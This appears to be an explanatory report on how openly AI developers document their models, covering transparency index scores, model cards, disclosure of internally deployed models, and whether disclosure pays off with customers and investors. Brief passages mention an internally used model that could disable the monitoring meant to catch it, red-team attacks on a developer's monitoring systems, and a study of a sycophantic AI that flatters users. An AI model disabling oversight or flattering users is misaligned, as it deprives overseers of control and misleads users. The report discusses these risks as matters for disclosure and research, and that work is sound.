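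Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Companies usually score higher on capabilities than on risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI score higher on risks. They describe in some detail how they looked for dangerous behaviour, but disclose little about which abilities they trained for or how to reproduce their benchmark results.

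Reporting also improved in some areas. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights from theft, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their weights. Anthropic also published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude, but no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model.

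### Which developers disclose the most?

| Company | Model scored | Main customers | Open weights | Report first drafted by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Businesses | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Businesses | No | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Businesses | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Both | No | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Both | No | Company | 41 |
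| Amazon | Nova Premier | Businesses | No | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Both | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Both | Yes | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Consumers | Yes | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Both | Yes | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Both | No | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Consumers | No | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Both | No | Researchers | 14 |

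Developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 23. One explanation is that a business takes on some of the risk of a model it builds into its own product, so it wants to know about training data and safeguards before buying. IBM advertises its models on this basis. A person choosing a chatbot can do much less with a list of data sources.

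The score gap between companies that sell to businesses and those that don't depends on only four companies that do, all of which wrote their own reports. Reports that companies wrote averaged 54 points, against 25 for those the researchers compiled. Who wrote the report can't explain the whole gap, because among the seven companies that wrote their own, the four selling to businesses averaged 68 and the other three 36. But Amazon sells to businesses and scored about the same as the large laboratories. One of the companies that refused to take part also argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

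Another possibility is that IBM and Writer have less to lose from disclosure. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Writer put its model's at $7–8 million. Details of how to build a relatively cheap model are probably worth less to rivals than details of how to build a frontier model. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much a company values it, rather than on pressures that all developers share. The scores don't establish this, because if disclosure harms OpenAI far more than IBM, the two could value transparency equally and still publish very different amounts.

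The large American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing ranking but have nothing to gain from a high one. All five belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers found no evidence that the Forum coordinates disclosures, but Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't, for its rewards to people who report flaws and its policy on deleting user data.

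A developer can release a model's weights and disclose little else. Developers of open models averaged 50 points and developers of closed ones 35, but high scores from IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open average. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. People can run and modify a model they download without learning which data the developer used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the open-source definition calls for.

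### What does a point in the index prove?

A company earns a point in the index by disclosing something specific enough to meet the indicator's definition, whether or not the disclosure is true or the practice it describes is sound. For example, a company could earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing reckless thresholds. The index also weights all indicators equally, so a log of software changes counts for as much as testing for dangerous abilities before release.

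The researchers generally award a point even when a developer lacks the information, as long as it says so and names the supplier or customer who has it, because this at least shows where the gap is. Writer scored 100% on usage data, yet Wan and colleagues note that Writer and IBM lack information from their customers about how much they use the models and for what. Writer probably earned some of its points by admitting that it doesn't know.

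The paper reproduces IBM's results on a test of harmful behaviour as an example of a detailed answer. The scores range from 0.81 to 0.87 across seven categories, including deception and violence. However, the results are labelled Granite 3.0, while the model being assessed was Granite 3.3. Readers also can't judge whether 0.87 is reassuring without knowing how hard the test was.

The scores depend on effort as well as openness. AI21 Labs gained 19 points by responding to its first score. For the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, the researchers searched for information themselves and also ran an AI agent. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, though it also returned material that only looked relevant. An ordinary customer is unlikely to find public information that specialists missed after weeks of searching.

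A developer's transparency score can depend heavily on the choice of questions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote. It placed xAI among the best developers, at around 80%, whereas the FMTI puts it joint last with 14 points. Almost half of the marks in the *Atlas* are for safety tests and severe risks such as weapons and hacking. Training data accounts for 15%, and the hardware, software and energy behind a model for only 5%.

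xAI had also changed. The FMTI scored Grok 3, for which xAI shared nothing about risks or safeguards, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documentation for the later Grok 4.1, which covered refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. Their system is cheap, at under $3 for all 50 models, and it can be repeated whenever a company updates its documents. It is also rougher. They describe their framework as having 23 subsections, but their own table lists 36, and a language model can mistake a confident paragraph for a detailed one. The FMTI remains the better guide to training data, computing power and use, but its 2025 scores are for models that most of these companies have since replaced.

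### What is in the model cards on Hugging Face?

The index covers only a few prominent companies, whereas most model cards are on Hugging Face. In a 2024 paper, Liang and colleagues surveyed about 32,000 of those cards and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were the most likely to be empty.

More recent studies found that almost all popular models had cards, but that the cards still had gaps on safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 85% stated a licence. About 75% had some safety content, but only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy.

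The 75% probably overstates how much users learn about safety. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords. They found terms for information security in 288 cards, for example, and terms for harmful bias in 183, but a card can contain such a term without reporting a test. Many developers warned only in general terms that the model may produce harmful content, without saying what went wrong or under what conditions. Developers also rarely explained in any standard way whether they had trained on text from another company's model, so a user can't tell where a model's refusal behavior came from.

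A model's popularity had almost no relation to how much its card contained on these subjects. The company that made it mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few and didn't mention Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen. People who download open models seem to put little pressure on developers to document them, or at least their pressure seems to have little effect.

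Mamirov and colleagues reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards using hand-defined categories. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Around 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially, and only about 20% addressed how to interpret the model's workings. The cards used 947 different section headings, including 97 for usage information. Mitchell and colleagues hoped in 2018 that standard cards would let users compare models, but users of these cards would first have to work out which headings mean the same thing.

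Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten cards more closely and found that all ten explained the quality of the training data, process or results. The cards gave much less attention to explainability, fairness and users' control over the model. Four of the five cards that earlier researchers had singled out for praise included a risk assessment, compared with two of the five for models that were trending at the time. Ten cards is a small sample, but the typical card is probably worse than these, since half of them were chosen as good examples.

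### When the report is late or never comes

A report is most useful when a model comes out, because that is when customers decide whether to adopt it and journalists decide what to write. In 2025, two of the largest developers released models without full documentation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a significant delay before Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers took up the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Its report on Llama 2 had set out which kinds of behaviour the model should avoid, but it provided no equivalent for Llama 4.

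These cases show that a voluntary promise to publish left Google free to decide when to do so, and that a company can stop producing a type of document between one model and the next. None of this establishes that the models were unsafe.

By 2026, the leading laboratories routinely published some test results with their main releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting scores on tests of software engineering and AI research as standard practice for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic released system cards with its September and November models. It also published detailed results for Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, before the model was generally available.

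The old gaps persisted, however. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 still barely describes the training data, so the model would probably lose most of the upstream points that Claude 4 lost. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that most notable models in 2025 came without their training code. Buyers therefore have to rely on their own tests and on whatever the developer chose to document. *MÖVE* (2026), a project that evaluates language models for the German public sector, similarly argues that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the public body that adopts the model. Its evaluators now check models' documentation against the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

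### What do developers disclose about models they use themselves?

AI companies use their most capable models to write code, generate training data and run experiments, sometimes well before anyone else has access. A system card normally appears when a model is released, so it can miss months of this use. Internal use also carries different risks from public release. A faulty model that helps train its successor could pass on its faults, and one with access to the company's systems could disable the monitoring meant to catch it.

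Public information about how AI developers use their own models internally is scattered. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and described how it watches its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic has disclosed that it used Mythos widely late in the model's own development, and that it allowed 24 hours for testing Mythos Preview's alignment before making it widely available to staff. It also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders can't easily reconcile this with METR's later estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, because Anthropic's figure is for individual workers and METR's is for research as a whole.

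Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about such models. They would start with four that they think reveal a lot at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

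It would be especially useful for companies to report what share of AI-written code their staff check, because a company can truthfully say its staff oversee that code whether they check 90% of it or 5%. But companies would be especially reluctant to publish a low figure, since it could draw attention from regulators.

Charnock and colleagues accept that full answers could expose a company's research plans, help attackers or push rivals to automate their own research faster. They recommend a short public summary, with sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted evaluators. They want an update every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the models changes significantly. California already requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see it.

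The main difficulty is checking what developers say about their internal models, because only the company and the people it invites can test them, whereas anyone can test a public model. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use against them later. This deters them only if someone eventually finds out what happened. Outside access gives more convincing evidence. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues also cite a 2026 METR report on the risks of internal use, the first to cover several companies. For that report, METR had access to the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

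## Does publishing win customers and users?

Customers sometimes respond to what an AI developer publishes, but most of the evidence comes from free downloads and online experiments. People in the experiments responded to short labels on a single subject, such as energy use or privacy, but no experiment tested a 200-page system card.

### An experiment with 42 model cards

The closest thing to a direct test was on Hugging Face in November 2022, when an employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The models dated from 2021 or 2022 and were all among the 5,000 most downloaded. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. Their comparison group was 92 randomly chosen models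 that met the same conditions but didn't get new cards.

They subtracted the change in downloads for the comparison group from the change for the models with new cards, to cancel out anything that affected both groups. They also divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, to keep a few very popular models from dominating the result.

The employee uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), while the comparison group rose by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. The average rise, weighted by batch size, is about 12%, but most of it comes from the second batch.

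Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the first batch, but this isn't convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. The small samples, which they also mention, seem a better explanation. With only 16 models, one or two that became popular for unrelated reasons could change the average a lot. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), still describes a moderate effect on downloads, but its abstract no longer mentions the experiment.

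Even a reliable 29% rise in downloads would be weak evidence of higher sales. A free download brings the developer no revenue, and many people who try a model never go on to use it. Some of the extra downloads may also have replaced downloads of similar models. The new cards combined instructions for using the model with information about its limits, so users may have valued a working code example more than the information about limits. Because a Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, the experiment didn't test whether users trust a developer more for volunteering information.

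Popular models tend to have better documentation. In October 2022, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) also found a strong correlation between popularity and the quality of documentation. But popularity could be the cause, since a developer with many users has more reason to write a good card. The kind of developer matters too. Liang and colleagues found that 67% of the top 100 cards included instructions for citing the model, compared with 14% of all cards, which suggests that research groups made many of the most popular models.

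Users seem to care most about practical help. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), the features that matter most in popular models' cards help a practitioner understand the model, try it, find related code and cite it. This fits the finding that a model's popularity had almost no relation to how much safety information its card contained. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so a full card is a poor guide to quality.

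Having a card also distinguishes a model less than it used to. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models have one, up from about 44% in 2022.

### What people choose when they see a label

Two experiments from 2026 observed people's choices instead of asking for their opinions. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people in Britain chose between two fictional AI models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. When they saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the weaker model, compared with 39.3% when they also saw an energy grade of F for the stronger model and B for the weaker.

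Both models were GPT-4o mini. But among people who saw the energy grades, those who chose the "efficient" model gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.3, while those who chose the other gave it 6.0. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. That is plausible, but people picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The participants had nothing at stake if the weaker model performed worse, so a business would probably be slower to switch. Still, a label that lets people compare products can move customers, including away from the developer that discloses. This may be one reason most companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave no energy figures.

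In the other experiment, 610 people played a shopping game for small amounts of real money. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered each player a standard basket worth 20 coins or an AI-personalised one worth 35. Players who took the AI basket had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller who would charge them 30 coins more. Some players knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a control version, players risked a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak.

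When players knew the risk was exactly 30%, about half used the AI in each version. When they knew only a range centered on 30%, 56% used it in the control version, but 42% did when data about their preferences could leak and 34% did when their age, gender and income could. A developer that gives a vague privacy warning may therefore lose users who would have accepted the same risk stated precisely.

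Players then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins (30 cents) in money, because the AI basket paid only 15 coins more than the standard one. Players who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay for verified disclosure.

The bids are weaker evidence than they look. Players could bid anything from 0 to 30, so people bidding at random would also have averaged 15. Bids were about as high in the control version, where players were paying to avoid a random surcharge and privacy wasn't involved. The label was also perfectly reliable, whereas research cited by Erlei and colleagues found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and apps' actual policies. The players' reaction to leaks is more persuasive. They raised their bids by about three coins after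 learning that their data had leaked, while players in the control version who had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs.

### What people say they want

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested how people respond to a label that discloses an AI system's fault. The 2,610 participants interacted with a sycophantic AI system, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, while the rest saw a plain notice that the system was AI, a warning about its sycophancy, or a stronger warning about the effects of sycophancy.

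Both warnings reduced trust in the system and people's stated likelihood of returning to it, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest, so the loss of goodwill was slight. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The warnings also did little to make people less susceptible to the system's advice, so they didn't protect users much. People who say they are less likely to return may return anyway.

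Interviews suggest why ordinary users rarely reward good documentation. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, recruited without any mention of privacy. Asked how they had chosen an AI tool, 14 mentioned its popularity, 12 how well it suited their needs, and seven its price. Seven brought up security or privacy without prompting, but ten said they couldn't find usable information about these when choosing.

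Ten of the 14 users who mentioned popularity took it as a sign that a tool was secure. One felt safe with ChatGPT because any problem he had would also affect everybody else. Such users don't treat a famous company's silence as a bad sign, so the unraveling argument applies only weakly to them.

Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed (15) had consulted companies' official documents, usually by skimming them, and eight doubted what companies wrote about their own security. Four wanted independent evaluations. News reports more visibly affected what people did. One user cut back on ChatGPT and stopped logging in after learning that other people's chats had appeared in Google results, and another avoided Grok because of articles about how it used data. The sample is small and the interviews were mainly about data practices, so they don't show how people would react to a safety test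 in a system card.

### Labels that say AI was used

Many studies of "AI disclosure" test how people react when they learn that AI produced what they are reading or hearing, not how they react to developers' transparency reports. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a study of 4,927 Americans, found that people trusted the same answers to search queries less when a label attributed them to generative AI. But the effect of such labels varies. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), a study of 40 news readers, found that only some disclosures of AI use lowered trust. *How to Disclose?* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to respond to voice chatbots that identified themselves as AI, and other research in which disclosure made viewers of short videos more willing to engage.

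None of this means that a developer loses trust by documenting its model. A bank's customers may dislike learning that they are talking to a chatbot, no matter how well the developer has documented the model.

Li and Aral also found that adding reference links to an AI answer made people trust it more, and that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. If customers treat system cards the same way, charts and citations could reassure people who never check them, and a developer could gain as much from a poor report as from a good one.

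### How a business buys an AI model

Business buyers have more reason to read the documents, and large firms employ staff to look for a product's faults. A large purchase typically goes through the stages below, although small firms skip many of them.

| Stage | What the buyer does | What a published report can provide | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Rules out unsuitable products | Intended uses, known limits, benchmark results | Whether the model is good at the buyer's own task |
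| Vendor questionnaire | Sends written questions from its security, privacy and legal staff | Ready answers on testing and safeguards | How the supplier will handle this customer's data |
| Trial and risk assessment | Tests the product and decides where a person must check its output | Weaknesses to test for | How often they appear in the buyer's own work |
| Contract | Negotiates data use, notice of changes, and who pays for which losses | Claims that the buyer can ask to have written into the contract | Whether the supplier will agree to be bound by them |
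| Renewal or new model version | Decides whether to repeat the checks | A new card or a log of changes | Whether its own product still works |

The third stage matters because developers' figures may not hold in the buyer's setting. Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between the performance model providers claimed and the performance independent users got.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue for documentation from the buyer's side. Engineers need to know whether they have the right to use the data behind a model, and legal and procurement staff need to judge whether the data is lawful and of good quality. If a card reports low accuracy on a topic, a bank or hospital can use that to estimate the risk of using the model for it. They also complain that system cards have no standard format, which makes suppliers hard to compare. This is a plausible account of how a report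 could help a sale, but they don't measure any sales. They also work for a software company that sells to businesses, and they use the paper to promote their own card format.

An AI supplier can answer some of a buyer's questions in advance by getting certified. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and have an outside auditor check that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the company's procedures and does not guarantee that any particular model is accurate or safe. The standard can also lead buyers who follow it to seek documents from their suppliers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that these buyers must carry out impact assessments, for which they can use the list of limitations in a supplier's system card.

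Evidence on whether certificates make people trust a product is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect, but also research in which security seals on shopping sites increased trust. In a survey it cites, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said that certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser, though they may not actually choose on that basis. AI practitioners interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves, and one wanted a central scheme so that companies couldn't make up their own labels. Most of this evidence concerns consumers, and a professional buyer whose employer requires a certificate may not care whether it inspires trust.

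Public-sector purchasing rules can have a stronger effect than any label. A public body normally publishes its requirements before it receives bids and applies them to every bidder. If it requires a model card or a test report, a developer without one can't win the contract, however low its bid.

### Do published reports shorten or win sales?

A published report can probably save a buyer time, but its format matters. In an experiment with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and ordinary people, *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a long report. All three groups did their tasks faster and better with the card. Compliance experts rated the card 69 and the report 58 on a standard usability scale. A very long system card may therefore be a poor format for a buyer's staff, even if it contains everything they need. The experiment only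 compared the two documents with each other, so it didn't measure how much time either would save a buyer who would otherwise have none.

The administrative savings are probably modest. If a developer answers 1,000 questionnaires a year and its published reports save three hours on each, it saves 3,000 hours, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. The larger gain would come from contracts that the developer would otherwise have lost, and outsiders can't count those. Even a developer that credits a sale to its transparency may not know what the buyer would have done without the report.

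Procurement also gives a developer more reason to write reports than to publish them. A business buyer can ask for a report under a confidentiality agreement, which is how software suppliers commonly share security audits. The developer can then make the sale without showing the report to rivals or journalists. Publishing mainly helps with buyers who draw up a shortlist before contacting anyone, and with small customers who lack the bargaining power to get a private briefing.

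### Do business customers demand more transparency?

Developers that sell mainly to businesses may have done so well in the Foundation Model Transparency Index because their customers demand transparency, or because they have less to lose by disclosing.

The scores on individual subjects suggest that both explanations are partly right. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which also sell to businesses, disclose the safeguards that customers can use in their own products, and customer demand is a good explanation for this. They do not disclose the size and make-up of their training data, which fear of rivals and copyright owners explains well.

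Business customers have reason to ask about training data, since they may worry about copyright claims. But instead of describing the data, a developer can offer to cover a customer's losses from such claims, as several large developers do. This is close to Grossman's warranty and lets the developer make the sale while keeping its data secret.

Two examples also cast doubt on the idea that business customers insist on full disclosure. Amazon sells to them despite its middling score. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computation and electricity it uses, which would have been risky if its customers had cared much about those figures.

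A company's fame may also matter. Writer and AI21 Labs are little known and may need good documents to get onto a buyer's shortlist, while purchasing departments already know Amazon. IBM doesn't fit this pattern, because it is famous and had the highest score.

Developers' sales records would be a better test than comparing 13 companies. A developer could publish detailed reports for some of its products before others, then compare how often it won contracts for each and how long buyers' reviews took. It would also need to record which buyers opened the reports, since the contents can't explain the choice of a buyer that never read them.

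## Do investors reward disclosure?

Companies that write about AI in their annual reports tend to be worth more, and to sell more, than similar companies that don't. But most of these companies, such as banks and manufacturers, are users of AI, and researchers counted what they wrote about using it. That differs from a developer's openness about its models and governance, and there is still little evidence on whether investors pay more for shares in developers that are more open.

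### How disclosure could raise a company's value

A share is worth the future payouts it entitles its owner to, discounted for waiting and for risk. Disclosure could make investors expect higher payouts, for example because customers buy more from a developer that documents its models well. It could also lower the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors demand for putting their money into the company. If payouts grow at a steady rate, a standard formula combines the two:

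value = next year's payout / (cost of capital − growth rate)

Suppose a developer will pay out $10 billion next year, its payouts grow by 3% a year, and investors demand a return of 10%. The company is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $143 billion. If better disclosure persuades investors to accept 9%, the same payouts make it worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.03), or about $167 billion, which is 17% more. Disclosure would have to raise every expected payout by 17% to get the same increase through sales.

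Investors might accept a lower return from a company that discloses more because they dislike uncertainty, as in Verrecchia's model, or because they worry less about trading with people who know more than they do. The usual objection, that someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies can ignore uncertainty about one of them because good and bad surprises mostly cancel out, is weaker for a large AI developer, since a bad surprise there could hurt many other shares at once. AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A report can also raise the cost of capital if it reveals a danger that investors had underestimated.

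Researchers look for these effects in several ways. An event study examines the days around an announcement. If a share rises by 3% when the market's movement implied a 1% rise, the "abnormal" return is 2%. Event studies isolate a piece of news well but miss information that investors absorb slowly. Tobin's Q compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, so it rises when investors become more optimistic about what the company will do with those assets. A panel regression follows many companies over several years. It can compare each company with its own past or with other companies in its industry, and the two comparisons can produce very different results.

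### Do companies gain by writing about AI?

In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues studied 2,615 American companies from 2005 to 2018, before most investors had heard of large language models. They searched the business descriptions in annual reports for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", then read each mention and labelled it actionable if it gave a detailed plan for using the technology, speculative if the plan was vague, and irrelevant if it had little to do with the company's own business.

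Basnet and colleagues compared each company with its own past and found that Tobin's Q rose by about 5% in the year after a company first mentioned AI in its report. The increase was 4.7% for actionable statements and 2.1% for speculative ones, but the second figure was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that investors can tell a real plan from opportunistic talk.

The figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because the estimate for irrelevant statements was also 4.7%. That estimate wasn't statistically significant, but it was much noisier, with only 79 irrelevant statements compared to 202 actionable ones. The reported p-value implies that the true effect of irrelevant statements could be anywhere from about −3% to +13%. So the study can't rule out that investors rewarded a passing mention of AI as much as a detailed plan.

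The event study also counts against the claim that the market reacts swiftly. It found no abnormal return in the three days around the filing, when valuable news should have moved the price. Investors may have needed longer to read the reports, or they may have learned about the AI projects elsewhere, from product launches or job advertisements. Companies with actionable plans later spent more on research and development, by two to three percentage points of total assets. This suggests the plans were real, but it also makes it hard to know whether investors valued the disclosure or the projects.

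Basnet and colleagues also compared companies that had mentioned AI with companies that had not yet done so. Three years after the first mention, Tobin's Q was 0.3 to 0.5 higher at the companies that had mentioned AI. The sample average was about 2. The two groups had moved in parallel before the first mention, which is decent evidence that the companies that mentioned AI weren't already gaining value faster, but the comparison still doesn't separate writing about AI from using it.

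In *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Cao, Liu and colleagues studied 4,290 American companies over a later period, from 2010 to 2023. They searched annual reports for AI terms and had ChatGPT read about 800 words around each one to judge whether the company was really discussing AI. The share of companies discussing AI rose from 2.4% to 20%. Companies that discussed AI had about 16% higher sales and 13.9% more employees in the following year than those that didn't.

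Cao and colleagues use a regression to compare the level of sales at different companies in the same industry, after controlling for total assets and a few other characteristics. They describe the difference in sales as an increase, but a company that had always sold 16% more than rivals of its size would produce the same result without growing.

The same researchers also studied disclosures of AI risks, which are closer to what a developer publishes in a system card. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* reports that companies that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile share prices, and option prices that implied more volatility to come. The simplest explanation is that riskier companies had more risks to report, and only about 1% of the annual reports in the sample contained such a disclosure. Still, these results don't suggest that describing risks calms investors.

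The link with growth did not appear when Galani, Rotaru and Dumitru (2026) looked at year-to-year changes. In *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations*, they found no material association between how often a company mentioned AI in its reports and short-term changes in its revenue, profit or number of employees. They used reports from 284 of the world's 300 largest companies by revenue. Between 2020 and 2024, the share that mentioned AI rose from 64% to 79%, and total mentions rose from 1,371 to 2,992. Galani and colleagues conclude that the mentions are better evidence of how companies want to appear than of what they have done with AI. They didn't examine share prices, so investors may have rewarded the mentions anyway.

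One study even found a negative link between disclosure and net profit. In *Driving Sustainable Value*, Bogdan, Hațegan and colleagues (2025) looked for AI disclosures by 55 companies listed in Bucharest between 2018 and 2022. They found none in the annual reports, so they checked the companies' websites for six technologies, including blockchain and the business software SAP, which most people wouldn't call AI. Companies that mentioned more of the six had lower net profits, but the number mentioned had no significant link with profit as a share of assets or of shareholders' equity.

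Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the companies were still paying for their new technology. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because the result appears in only one of three measures of profit and the sample is only 55 companies. If the explanation is right, the cost came from installing the software rather than from mentioning it on a website, which was practically free.

### When growth comes before disclosure

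Suppose that writing about AI has no effect on a company's growth. Ten companies are growing at 20% a year and another ten at 5%. The fast growers have money for AI projects, so six of them mention AI in their reports, compared with two of the slow growers. The eight companies that mention AI then grow by 16.25% on average, and the twelve that don't by 10%. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that disclosure predicts about six extra percentage points of growth, even though it didn't cause the difference.

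Selection occurs when the companies that disclose were different to begin with. Reverse causation is a related problem, in which the supposed result comes first. A company whose share price has doubled can sell new shares, hire AI engineers with the money and describe their work in its next annual report. Both problems are plausible here, since Cao and colleagues found that larger, younger and more highly valued companies were more likely to disclose AI.

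Basnet and colleagues compared each company with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a good location or a long-standing culture. This method doesn't remove the effect of changes that happen together, such as when a new chief executive arrives, starts an AI programme and hires better people to write the annual report in the same year.

### Could anyone measure the reward for openness?

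None of these four studies measured disclosure in a way that would capture a system card. A bank that wrote "we use machine learning to detect fraud" could count as disclosing AI, while Google's delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 would not have changed how the researchers classified its parent company.

A more direct test would be an event study of the days when listed developers publish their reports. But a system card normally comes out with a new model, so the share price responds to both. A card published after the model's release, like the one for Gemini 2.5, would make the two effects easier to separate, but a single event is weak evidence. Suppose that a share's three-day abnormal return typically varies by 3% for unrelated reasons, and that a good report adds 0.5%. A researcher would need about 140 reports to distinguish the average effect from chance. For a company like Alphabet or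 Amazon, which sells many things besides AI models, the effect would probably be smaller and the number of reports needed larger.

An effect too small to measure could still matter. The New Republic cites estimates of $1.5 to $2 trillion for Anthropic's value at its stock market listing. If openness raised that value by a tenth of one percent, shareholders would gain $1.5 to $2 billion, far more than the documents could plausibly cost to write. An alarming report could likewise lower the value by billions of dollars without any of these methods detecting it. So the lack of a measured reward is not a good reason for a developer to stop publishing, nor does it justify promising developers that publishing will lower their cost of capital.

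### What investors ask for

The information investors say they want suggests which disclosures they might pay for. Before Anthropic published its offering document, analysts at the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance 8.0. They expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on what the document revealed. They didn't know whether the founders would control the company through special shares, or whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, would keep its status.

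The analysts started near the top of that range, so the document could lower Anthropic's score by 2.5 points but raise it by only half a point. Under the unraveling argument, investors assume the worst until a company proves otherwise, so the analysts would have started near 5.5. But Anthropic's silence was not much of a signal, because the company would soon have to publish the information anyway.

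PitchBook's analysts also applied the cost-of-capital argument. They expected investors to demand a higher return to compensate for risk unless the document contained a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. Most of what a system card contains, such as safety test results and details of training data, would not have addressed this concern about dependence on suppliers.

Partnership on AI's complaint that ordinary financial filings are too narrow has some merit. As Cao and colleagues note, American rules have no explicit standard for what a listed company should report about AI, so each company chooses its own topics and level of detail. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these filings, has warned companies against making exaggerated claims about AI ("AI washing"), but a rule against exaggeration doesn't make them report the same information. System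 cards don't solve the problem, since they have no standard format either.

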